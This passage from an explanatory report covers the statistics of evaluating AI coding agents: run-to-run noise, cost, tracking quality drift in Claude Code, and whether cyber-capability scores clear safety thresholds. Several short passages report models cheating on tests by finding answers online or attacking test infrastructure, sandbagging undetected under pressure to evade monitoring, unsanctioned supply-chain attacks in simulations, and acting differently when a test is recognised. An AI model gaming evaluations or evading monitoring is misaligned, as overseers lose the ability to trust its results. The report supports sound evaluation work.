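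How evaluators count attempts that exploit a loophole, for example by finding the solution online, can affect a score more than any random error. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol as about 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, these attempts score zero, and the operators take down submissions that cheat.

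### What remained a year later

The hidden test flights came from 2006, the same year as the flights the agents used to check their progress. To see whether the improvements would last, the researchers retrained the programs from the two deep studies and scored them on a million flights from 2007.

| | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
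| Attempts within the rules that scored below the starting program, of 446 | 0 | 33 |
| Typical standard deviation between attempts | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Spread of the six pairing averages | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Only a third of the average gain remained on the 2007 flights. The starting program scored slightly better on these than on the 2006 flights, so the drop was not simply because the 2007 flights were harder to predict. Much of what the agents had found was apparently specific to 2006, though the researchers did not test why. More attempts or more 2006 flights would not have revealed this systematic error.

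The smaller differences make ranking even less practical. By the planning rule, detecting the widest gap among the six pairings would take about 130 attempts with each pairing on the 2007 flights, instead of 20. Detecting the larger model's lead would take 82 instead of 21. Pi's extra benefit from that model was no longer distinguishable from chance.

Keeping the best of three still helped, but the gain was about a quarter as large. Within a pairing, the rank correlation between attempts' 2006 and 2007 scores was only 0.38, so the best program for one year was often not the best for the next. A team whose data change over time should hold back the most recent data until it has chosen a program, then test the program on them once to see how much of the gain remains.

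### Cost beside quality

On DeepSeek V4 Flash, hosted by Ollama Cloud, an attempt cost an average of $0.08 in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code at published rates. Most of the difference came from the prompt cache. An agent resends its growing transcript to the model at every step, so the models in the six-pairing study read about 74 tokens for every token they wrote. Hosting companies store recently processed text and charge much less when an agent sends it again. Ollama Cloud served 97 to 98 percent of pi's input from this cache, but only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's.

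With pi's cache share, Claude Code's attempts would have cost about $0.20 each. The cache therefore accounts for a ninefold difference in cost, and Claude Code's heavier token use accounts for the rest. On the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the same host, Claude Code got 96 to 97 percent of its input from the cache. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it got only 4 and 11 percent in two attempts, while the other harnesses got at least 83 percent. The fault therefore depended on both the harness and the model, and comparing scores would not reveal it.

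Three attempts were enough to show a 23-fold difference in cost, but they would not be enough to establish a small one, because the cost of identical attempts varies. Three identical attempts with Hermes on the same model cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

On other coding tasks, too, harnesses differed much more in cost than in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold, while pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points. Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks and found that a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference too small to show which solves more tasks.

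The harness with the shortest instructions can still use the most tokens. Mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each step, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task to Claude Code's 104, and its transcript grew with each step, so it used the most tokens of the three harnesses tested.

Looking at cost and quality together can change the choice of model. In the flight-delay study, one attempt with GLM-5.3 cost about $9.50 on average and gave a median AUC of 0.7482. Three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash cost about $1.90 in total, and the best of them had a median AUC of 0.7473. For about $6, a team could make ten attempts with the smaller model and expect the best program to beat one from a single attempt with the larger model. These costs use list prices without cache discounts and exclude the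 work of checking ten programs for violations.

A program with a higher AUC isn't always more useful either. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two of the delivered classifiers, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, in a hypothetical business with a million cases a month, 1% of them positive. If staff could review 20,000 cases, the classifier with the higher AUC would catch 1,351 positives and the other 1,287. If they could review only 5,000, it would catch 562 and the other 603. The AUC reflects the whole ranking of cases, but a business with few reviewers uses only the top of it. A team should compare programs on the decision it will use them to make.

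### How far the numbers carry

All the flight-delay figures come from one task with one dataset. The spread between attempts could be much smaller on a task that leaves an agent less freedom, or larger on one that takes weeks, so a team needs to estimate the standard deviation on its own task before it uses the planning rule. The AUCs are also a poor measure of how well the agents can forecast delays, because the departure time in the data was the time the flight actually left, although the instructions called it the scheduled time. Every agent had the same data, so the comparisons between attempts are still fair.

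The models were all open-weight, and closed models might vary less. Small comparisons of harnesses with closed models have also been inconclusive, though. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private coding tasks, and it scored 48.8 percent in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0 percent in a neutral one. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 10 points in the neutral harness's favor to 7.5 in Anthropic's. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's harness than in the neutral one, again well within the noise.

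The researchers also reached the models through hosting companies, whose software, load and routing can change at any time. The measured spread includes the effects of any such changes, as it would for most teams. The choice of host can also matter. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics contest 32 times at each of several hosts, and the results differed surprisingly between hosts. A team that tests a pairing at one host and then deploys it at another would need to test it again.

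## Detecting whether a deployed coding agent has become worse

A team that tests an agent before adopting it learns about only one version, and the provider can later change the servers, the harness or the default settings without changing the product's name. Users have repeatedly complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic has twice investigated these complaints and found real faults, which its own evaluations had missed or understated. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, however, that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded.

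### The server faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes bugs in the systems that run its models. On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Another bug occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely next token.

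A fault that affects so few requests barely changes an average score. Suppose misrouting lowered an agent's success rate from 80 to 60 percent. If it affected 0.8 percent of attempts, the average would fall by 0.16 points, and by the rule of sixteen, detecting that drop would take about a million tasks before the change and a million after. Even if it affected 16 percent of attempts, the average would fall by only 3.2 points, and detecting that would take 2,500 tasks in each period. Some users fared much worse than the average because routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too.

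Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. These evaluations also failed to detect the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and an attempt that recovers still passes a pass-or-fail test. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. Anthropic later developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

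### The product changes of 2026

In spring 2026 the servers were working properly, and the faults were in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits. It restored the higher default on April 7 after users objected.
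- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, usually, no more than 100 in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

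Anthropic doesn't say how many users were affected, although it says that most kept the medium default. Its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3 percent drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one of which showed it. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be the kind of result that running many evaluations can produce by chance. It is also smaller than 3.5 points, the smallest drop that one run of each version on 500 shared tasks could establish.

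The idle-session bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use. A normal benchmark with any number of tasks would have missed it, because agents in a benchmark work without hour-long breaks. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has more staff use the public version. It also puts changes that might reduce quality through a trial period, then releases them gradually.

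### Fifty tasks a day

Outsiders can rerun an agent on a fixed set of tasks and track its score. MarginLab does this every day with a selection from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that MarginLab runs the tasks directly in Claude Code, so changes to the product can affect the results. In January 2026, each daily run had 50 tasks, and MarginLab treated a change of more than 14 points as significant.

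The 14 points come from the ordinary margin for a score of 50 percent:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.139

In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, one commenter said a daily threshold that wide was meaningless. Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. MarginLab's developer said 50 tasks cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so Press's proposal would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

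The 14-point margin includes task-sampling noise, which is irrelevant if the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks. Under Wang's model of task difficulty, half of the variance at a score of 50 percent comes from run-to-run noise. The daily score would then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a change of 9.8 points from a well-measured baseline would be statistically significant. A single day's score would still be far too noisy to detect small declines reliably. With the 14-point threshold, a real fall of 5 points would trigger an alarm on only about one day in 26.

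Combining results from several days gives a more useful test. MarginLab later used thresholds of 4.8 points for 350 results (a week) and 2.3 points for 1,400 (four weeks). In January 2026, its monthly figures showed a significant drop of about 4 percent. Around the same time, Anthropic said it had introduced a fault in Claude Code on January 26 and removed it on January 28. This fault can explain little of the drop, because scores on those three days would have to be 40 points below normal to lower a thirty-day average by 4.

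Pooling also delays detection and can hide a short fault. The decline in Opus 4.1 in August 2025 lasted 56.5 hours. If it had lowered scores by 10 points throughout, a weekly average would have fallen by 3.4 points, less than the weekly threshold.

Detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent takes as much data as detecting a 5-point lead between two agents. An unpaired comparison needs roughly 1,000 tasks in each period, and one paired by task needs 512. At 50 tasks a day, that is about three weeks before the change and three weeks after, or ten days before and ten after with pairing. If the baseline is already long enough to have almost no error, about five new days are enough. However, a fault that affects other kinds of work won't show up in the same 50 tasks, no matter how many days of results the tracker pools.

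### False alarms from testing every day

Daily tests produce false alarms for the same reason as comparisons of many pairs of agents. If each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

One remedy is to divide the 5 percent false-alarm rate among the 30 tests. A day's score must then differ from the baseline by at least 3.14 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as a change, and keeping 80 percent power takes about twice as many attempts per day.

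Judging a change by eye produces even more false alarms. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one unchanged model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems. Scores ranged from 81.3 to 86.0 percent, and 22 percent of the pairs of runs differed by at least 3 points. A paired test on the individual problems raised no false alarms. Because the model never changed, the experiment can't show how many real declines the test would catch.

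A sequential test is designed for data that arrive day by day. The classic version, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total of how far scores have fallen short:

new total = max(0, old total + baseline − today's score − allowance)

Suppose the baseline is 50 percent, the daily standard deviation is 5 points and the allowance is 2.5. A score of 44 adds 3.5 to the total, and a score of 52 subtracts 4.5, though the total never goes below zero. Ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, but a lasting decline keeps raising the total. If the alarm is set at 25, standard tables for normally distributed data give one false alarm in about 930 days. The test detects a lasting 5-point fall after about 10 days on average and a 10-point fall after about four, without anyone having to choose a window in advance.

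AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* page describes a tracker that uses the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM. Each set of tests needs ten days of data before it can raise an alarm. For tool use, which is noisier, the test statistic must also stay above its threshold for three daily runs in a row. The coding set has seven tasks, each attempted seven times in each of six runs a day. These 294 daily attempts greatly reduce run-to-run noise, but they cover only seven tasks. They also go through Anthropic's API, so they could not have detected the faults of spring 2026, which did not affect the API.

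### Choosing what to measure

Fixing the comparisons in advance also limits false alarms. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, compared ten-day windows using a threshold set before the experiment. The tests ran through Claude Code but used exam-style questions instead of coding tasks. Opus 5.5 had been always right or always wrong on about 97 percent of 2,336 candidate questions, so NinjaHawk kept 78 that it sometimes got right, which are more useful for detecting a small change.

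The score was 58.4 percent in the first ten days, 59.2 in the next ten and 57.1 in the ten after that. Neither change met the threshold, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more. An audit also found eight apparently wrong answers in the key and around 30 ambiguous questions among 80. A wrong key affects every ten-day period alike, so it makes the test less sensitive but does not create a false decline.

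NinjaHawk also lowered the reasoning effort to see whether the test would detect the change. Lowering it from high to medium, as Anthropic did in March 2026, reduced accuracy by 4.2 points, plus or minus 3.9, and output tokens by 26 percent. Low effort reduced accuracy by 8.3 points and tokens by 62 percent. Token counts can therefore reveal a cut in effort before scores do, although fewer tokens could also mean a model has become more efficient. When NinjaHawk substituted the older Opus 5, the test could not reliably distinguish the two models by accuracy.

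NinjaHawk keeps the version of Claude Code fixed, which makes a change in the model easier to isolate, but the test can miss faults in newer versions of Claude Code. Updating Claude Code with every release would include those faults in the measurements, but the results would not show whether the model or Claude Code had caused a decline.

### What users notice

Users try an agent on far more kinds of work than a benchmark contains, including long sessions with breaks. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 some users had cancelled their Claude Code subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic's evaluations had initially shown no decline. The users had noticed a real problem, but they could not determine its cause or size from their experience alone.

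The AMD complaint included data from 6,852 sessions. According to the blog Rentier Digital, the median length of the model's visible thinking fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March, and the number of files it read before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. A Claude Code team member posting as bcherny replied that a recent change had hidden the thinking from the display without reducing it. That could explain much of the drop in visible thinking, but not the drop in files read. The lower default effort is a plausible cause of the second drop, though the work itself may also have changed between January and March.

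Impressions without logs are much weaker evidence. In the Hacker News discussion, a developer of another AI product described announcing improvements that had not reached users, who immediately praised the return of the missing performance. Complaints can also increase because projects grow more complicated or because people have read other complaints.

### Comparing live versions

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version of a product during the same period. Differences in users' projects and expectations balance out on average, and the test covers people's real work. Suppose users undo the agent's changes in 20 percent of sessions. Detecting a rise to 21 percent takes about 25,600 users per version, with one session each. A large provider could collect that many sessions quickly, but an outsider can't assign customers to versions.

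Some of the methods would have caught Anthropic's faults better than others. The fixed test in the table runs daily in the current version of Claude Code, and the A/B test compares the product before and after each change.

| Fault | Fixed test | User reports | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | Unlikely when few requests are affected | Likely from users whose sessions stay on the wrong servers | Only if the two groups use different routing |
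| Lower default effort, 2026 | Easier to see in token counts than in scores | Likely | Likely, but some users may prefer the shorter waits |
| Reasoning lost after an idle hour, 2026 | Missed unless a task includes an idle hour | Likely | Likely if it includes long sessions |
| Limits on answer length, 2026 | Needs many attempts | Hard to separate from the release of Opus 4.7 the same day | Likely if both groups use the same model |

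An A/B test also needs an outcome that changes with the agent's quality. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied a natural experiment that resembles an A/B test. A US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared the pull requests (proposed code changes) of 297 Fable 5 users with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

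The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, with a 95 percent interval of −1.4 to 4.3. A large gap on a fixed test was therefore not matched by a clear change in this live outcome. The rate had little room to rise, because the Fable 5 users were already merging about 93 percent of their pull requests before the model's release. An increase of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would have cut the unmerged share by more than half.

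Merging was also a lenient test. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95 percent were merged by the person who opened them, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. A weaker model could leave developers with more corrections to make before merging without changing the merge rate.

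## Deciding whether a score clears a threshold

Some decisions depend on whether a score clears a fixed threshold. A company may adopt an agent only if it succeeds on 90 percent of tasks, and an AI developer may tighten security once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack. Scores near the threshold have the same kinds of error as other scores, but a mistake in one direction can do far more harm than one in the other.

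The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result of the second kind on December 1, 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models in Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest test of its type. The whole network is one task, so each run is a single attempt to compromise it without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost.

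| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The five hours in Constantin's headline come from the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, which took about a third of the median time.

Some test conditions made the task hard. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no weak route for the models to find. Its design followed many standard defensive practices, and the models had no login credentials or internet access. Other conditions made the task easier. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network or responding, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards,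 so the results describe the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

### What a few runs can support

If a model's true success rate on a task is p and its runs are independent, it succeeds in all n runs with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

Ten successes in ten runs give a lower bound of about 74 percent on the success rate. The bound is 78 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 in 12 and 76 percent for GPT-6 Astra's 11 in 11. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bound to 66 percent, but AISI was right to leave it out because the fault had nothing to do with the model. That reason would not justify leaving out a run that reached its own step limit.

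The same calculation works for failures. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the upper bound on its success rate is about 26 percent. A model that succeeds one time in four will fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time, so ten failures are poor evidence that a model can't do the task.

For larger samples there is a shortcut, the rule of three. With no events in n attempts, the upper bound p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. The upper bound is therefore about

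3 / n

The rule gives 30 percent for ten attempts, which is a little high, and 3 percent for 100, where the exact answer is 2.95 percent. Showing that an event happens less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 attempts without the event occurring, and showing less than 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

The rule applies to any record without failures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which a model faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If there were 100 tests, a record of no attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of 3 percent. The bound also doesn't carry over to other situations. In different simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services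 the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

That limit applies to Zero Energy too. The 78 percent describes GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this one network. A claim about hardened networks in general has a sample of one network, and one success in one attempt gives a lower bound of 5 percent.

### How the result bears on the "Critical" rating

The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, is called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

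OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, three months before AISI published its result. The evidence OpenAI described was mostly about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination (the model might have seen the answers in training). It built a new set of 20 recent flaws, and Astra still did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy adds evidence about complete attacks, and AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

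Both criteria concern what a model can do, and neither specifies a success rate. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. The lower bound on its success rate is only about 9 percent, but the three successes show that it can complete the network. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so pass@k is a better guide to this kind of danger than pass^k. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts show that it is also dependable, at least on this network.

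The remaining doubts are about validity. The configuration error started the models roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so the result is weak evidence about whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. It is also debatable whether a network with no one defending it counts as fully hardened.

Another outside test had more mixed results. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 percent on challenges rated Hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. Astra's rating still seems justified, because a model has to meet only one of the criteria and OpenAI had separate evidence for the other. The rating would be more debatable if it rested on Zero Energy alone.

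### A pass mark of 90 percent

Suppose a company will adopt an agent only if it succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, and the agent passes 92 of 100 test tasks. The score clears the threshold, but an agent with a true success rate of exactly 90 percent would pass at least 92 tasks in 32 percent of such 100-task tests.

For a one-sided 95 percent bound, the Wilson formula uses z = 1.645 instead of 1.96, because all of the 5 percent error is on one side. The centre is 90.9 percent and the half-width is 4.5 points, so the lower bound is about 86 percent and the upper bound is about 95 percent. The threshold lies between them, so we can't tell from this test whether the agent meets it.

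With 100 tasks, the agent would have to pass 95 for its Wilson bound to reach 90 percent, or 96 under an exact binomial calculation. With about 610 tasks, a score of 92 percent would be enough, but an agent with a true rate of 92 percent would clear the threshold only about half the time. That agent would need about 1,300 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of clearing it.

An evaluator can show that a rate is high enough only if the lower bound is above the threshold, and that it is low enough only if the upper bound is below the threshold.

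| Claim | Bound to check | Test result | Bound | Established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds at least 90 percent of the time | Lower | 92 of 100 | 86 percent | No |
| The model can breach this network more than half the time | Lower | 12 of 12 | 78 percent | Yes |
| The model can breach this network less than 10 percent of the time | Upper | 0 of 10 | 26 percent | No |
| The agent issues wrong refunds in fewer than 2 percent of cases | Upper | 0 of 300 | 1 percent | Yes |

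### Showing that a new version is no worse

A team that updates an agent often just wants to know that the new version is not worse by an amount that matters. Medical researchers face the same question when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one, and they answer it with a non-inferiority test. The team first chooses a margin M, the largest loss it would accept. The new version passes if

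new score − old score − 1.645 × standard error of the difference > −M

Suppose the old version scores 80 percent on 500 tasks, the new one scores 79 percent on the same tasks, and the margin is 3 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired standard error is about 1.8 points. The new version could therefore be almost 4 points worse, more than the margin, so it fails the non-inferiority test. An ordinary significance test, which requires evidence that the new version is worse, would find no significant decline. A team might take that as permission to release the update, but it doesn't show that any decline is smaller than 3 points.

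On 2,000 shared tasks, the same scores would rule out a loss of more than 2.5 points, and the new version would pass. On 20,000 tasks, the one-point decline would be statistically significant, but the new version would still pass because a real loss of about one point is within the margin. If the two versions are equally good, the team needs about 1,100 shared tasks for an 80 percent chance of showing it.

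The team has to set the margin before it sees the scores, or it can always find one that the new version meets. It should also keep comparing new versions with a fixed reference version. If each version were compared only with the previous one, five successive updates could each lose 2 points and pass, even though the total loss would be 10 points.

### How the costs of error set the required confidence

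The 95 percent in these examples is a convention. The confidence a decision really needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that an agent meets the mark, A the cost of adopting one that doesn't, and R the cost of rejecting one that does. Adopting has an expected cost of (1 − q)A, and rejecting has an expected cost of qR. Adopting is the better choice when

q > A / (A + R)

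Requiring 95 percent confidence therefore makes sense when a wrong adoption does 19 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If the two errors are equally harmful, 50 percent is enough. A developer who is choosing between two coding agents at the same price and can switch back next month is roughly in this position, and should take the one with the higher score, however small the lead. If a bad agent could do 999 times as much harm as a missed opportunity, the required confidence is 99.9 percent.

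The formula requires the probability that the agent meets the mark, which a Bayesian calculation provides and a confidence bound does not. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, 92 passes out of 100 give a 69 percent probability that the true rate is above 90 percent. The company should then adopt the agent if a wrong adoption would cost less than about 2.2 times as much as a wrong rejection. That may well be true for an agent that drafts replies for staff to check, but probably not for one that issues refunds unattended.

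By the same reasoning, a developer should add safeguards against a dangerous capability when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds F / (F + D), where F is the loss from a false alarm and D is the loss from missing a real danger. If missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards once the probability exceeds 1 percent. A developer that waits until it is 95 percent sure is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as missing a real danger.

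These costs are usually guesses, but a rough ratio is still better than a default that nobody chose. An evaluator can also test more before deciding. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. But an evaluator who checks an ordinary bound after every run and stops as soon as it clears the threshold will pass too many bad agents, for the same reason that daily monitoring produces false alarms.

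### Safety margins and the burden of proof

Developers have acted on dangerous capabilities before they were sure of them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and added monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. It did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until September 1. In effect, OpenAI was checking whether the upper bound on Astra's capability reached the threshold, though it used expert judgment instead of a formula.

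Anthropic had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework built a safety margin into its tests, with an alert threshold meant to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing.

OpenAI's definition of Critical gives no success rate, number of attempts or confidence level, and words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgment. Exact numbers would be easier for outsiders to check, but a badly chosen benchmark would make them easy to meet, so some judgment is unavoidable.

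When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a model fails at an attack in all ten attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, so the developer can release the model if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is its incentives. The developer controls the model and decides how hard to test it. If only proof of danger can delay a release, a developer that tests less is less likely to find a reason for delay. The developer also gains from the release, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

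The main objection to a strict standard is that no one can prove a negative, so the standard could block harmless models forever. Precaution can also hinder legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop such work, including work to defend computer systems, and expected them to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. Showing that a model succeeds on one network less than 1 percent of the time takes 300 runs that all fail. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, they would cost about $50,000, a small expense for a company releasing a leading model. Showing the same for hardened networks in general would take 300 different networks, and AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so a developer would need another kind of evidence, such as the model's consistent failure at easier steps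 that any such attack requires. On balance, the developer should carry the burden of proof, but the standard has to allow such evidence.

After a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That average overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitoring to catch misuse, so what matters is how often a determined attacker gets past all the safeguards.

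### When a test tries too little

The upper bounds above hold only for the set-up in the test. A model may fail because it ran out of tokens, had a poor harness or received an unhelpful prompt, and may succeed once someone fixes the problem. Researchers call this under-elicitation, a systematic error that makes capability look lower than it is. A test with too little effort therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. According to Thesis9, AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. More failed runs in the same set-up would tighten the statistical bound, but they would not make success under those other conditions any less likely.

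An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability therefore has to try about as hard as a capable attacker would, and report how much effort that took. In the April test, AISI plotted progress through the network's 32 steps against the number of tokens spent, up to 100 million per attempt for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Partial progress is more informative than a record of failures alone because it can show how close a model is to finishing.

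A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when the company's researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen such evasion mostly when it told the model to evade, but the finding still makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens any inference from test results to behaviour in use.

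AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' abilities in a network like this one, since better prompts or tools could only have helped them. But 78 percent isn't necessarily a floor for attacks on a real company. The models had a head start and nobody was trying to stop them, and both conditions could have raised their success rate above what it would be against a defended network.

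## Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

If an agent could be run without limit on an endless supply of similar tasks, its SWE-bench Verified score would have no random error. The score would be the exact rate at which the agent's patches (its proposed code changes) pass the tests. A software team, however, wants to know how often the agent produces code the team can use. The score's validity is the degree to which the pass rate reflects the rate of usable code, and more runs or tasks of the same kind cannot improve it.

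### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark: many tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

The auditors started with the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The auditors found that 35.5 percent of these tasks had tests that required one particular implementation. Another 18.8 percent had tests for features that the task description did not mention, and 5.1 percent had other faults.

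In one task, the agent has to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Another task comes from a fix that resolved three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

The combined fault rate of 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks the auditors chose, which a model had often failed. The 82 faulty tasks they found make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for Epoch AI, had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, after finding 14 faulty tasks among 40 that none of the top five agents had solved. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page now carries the label "Flawed".

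If all 82 tasks were impossible for an agent that had not seen the answers, such an agent could score at most 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. The limit is approximate, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, but it left little room for real progress.

### Leaked answers

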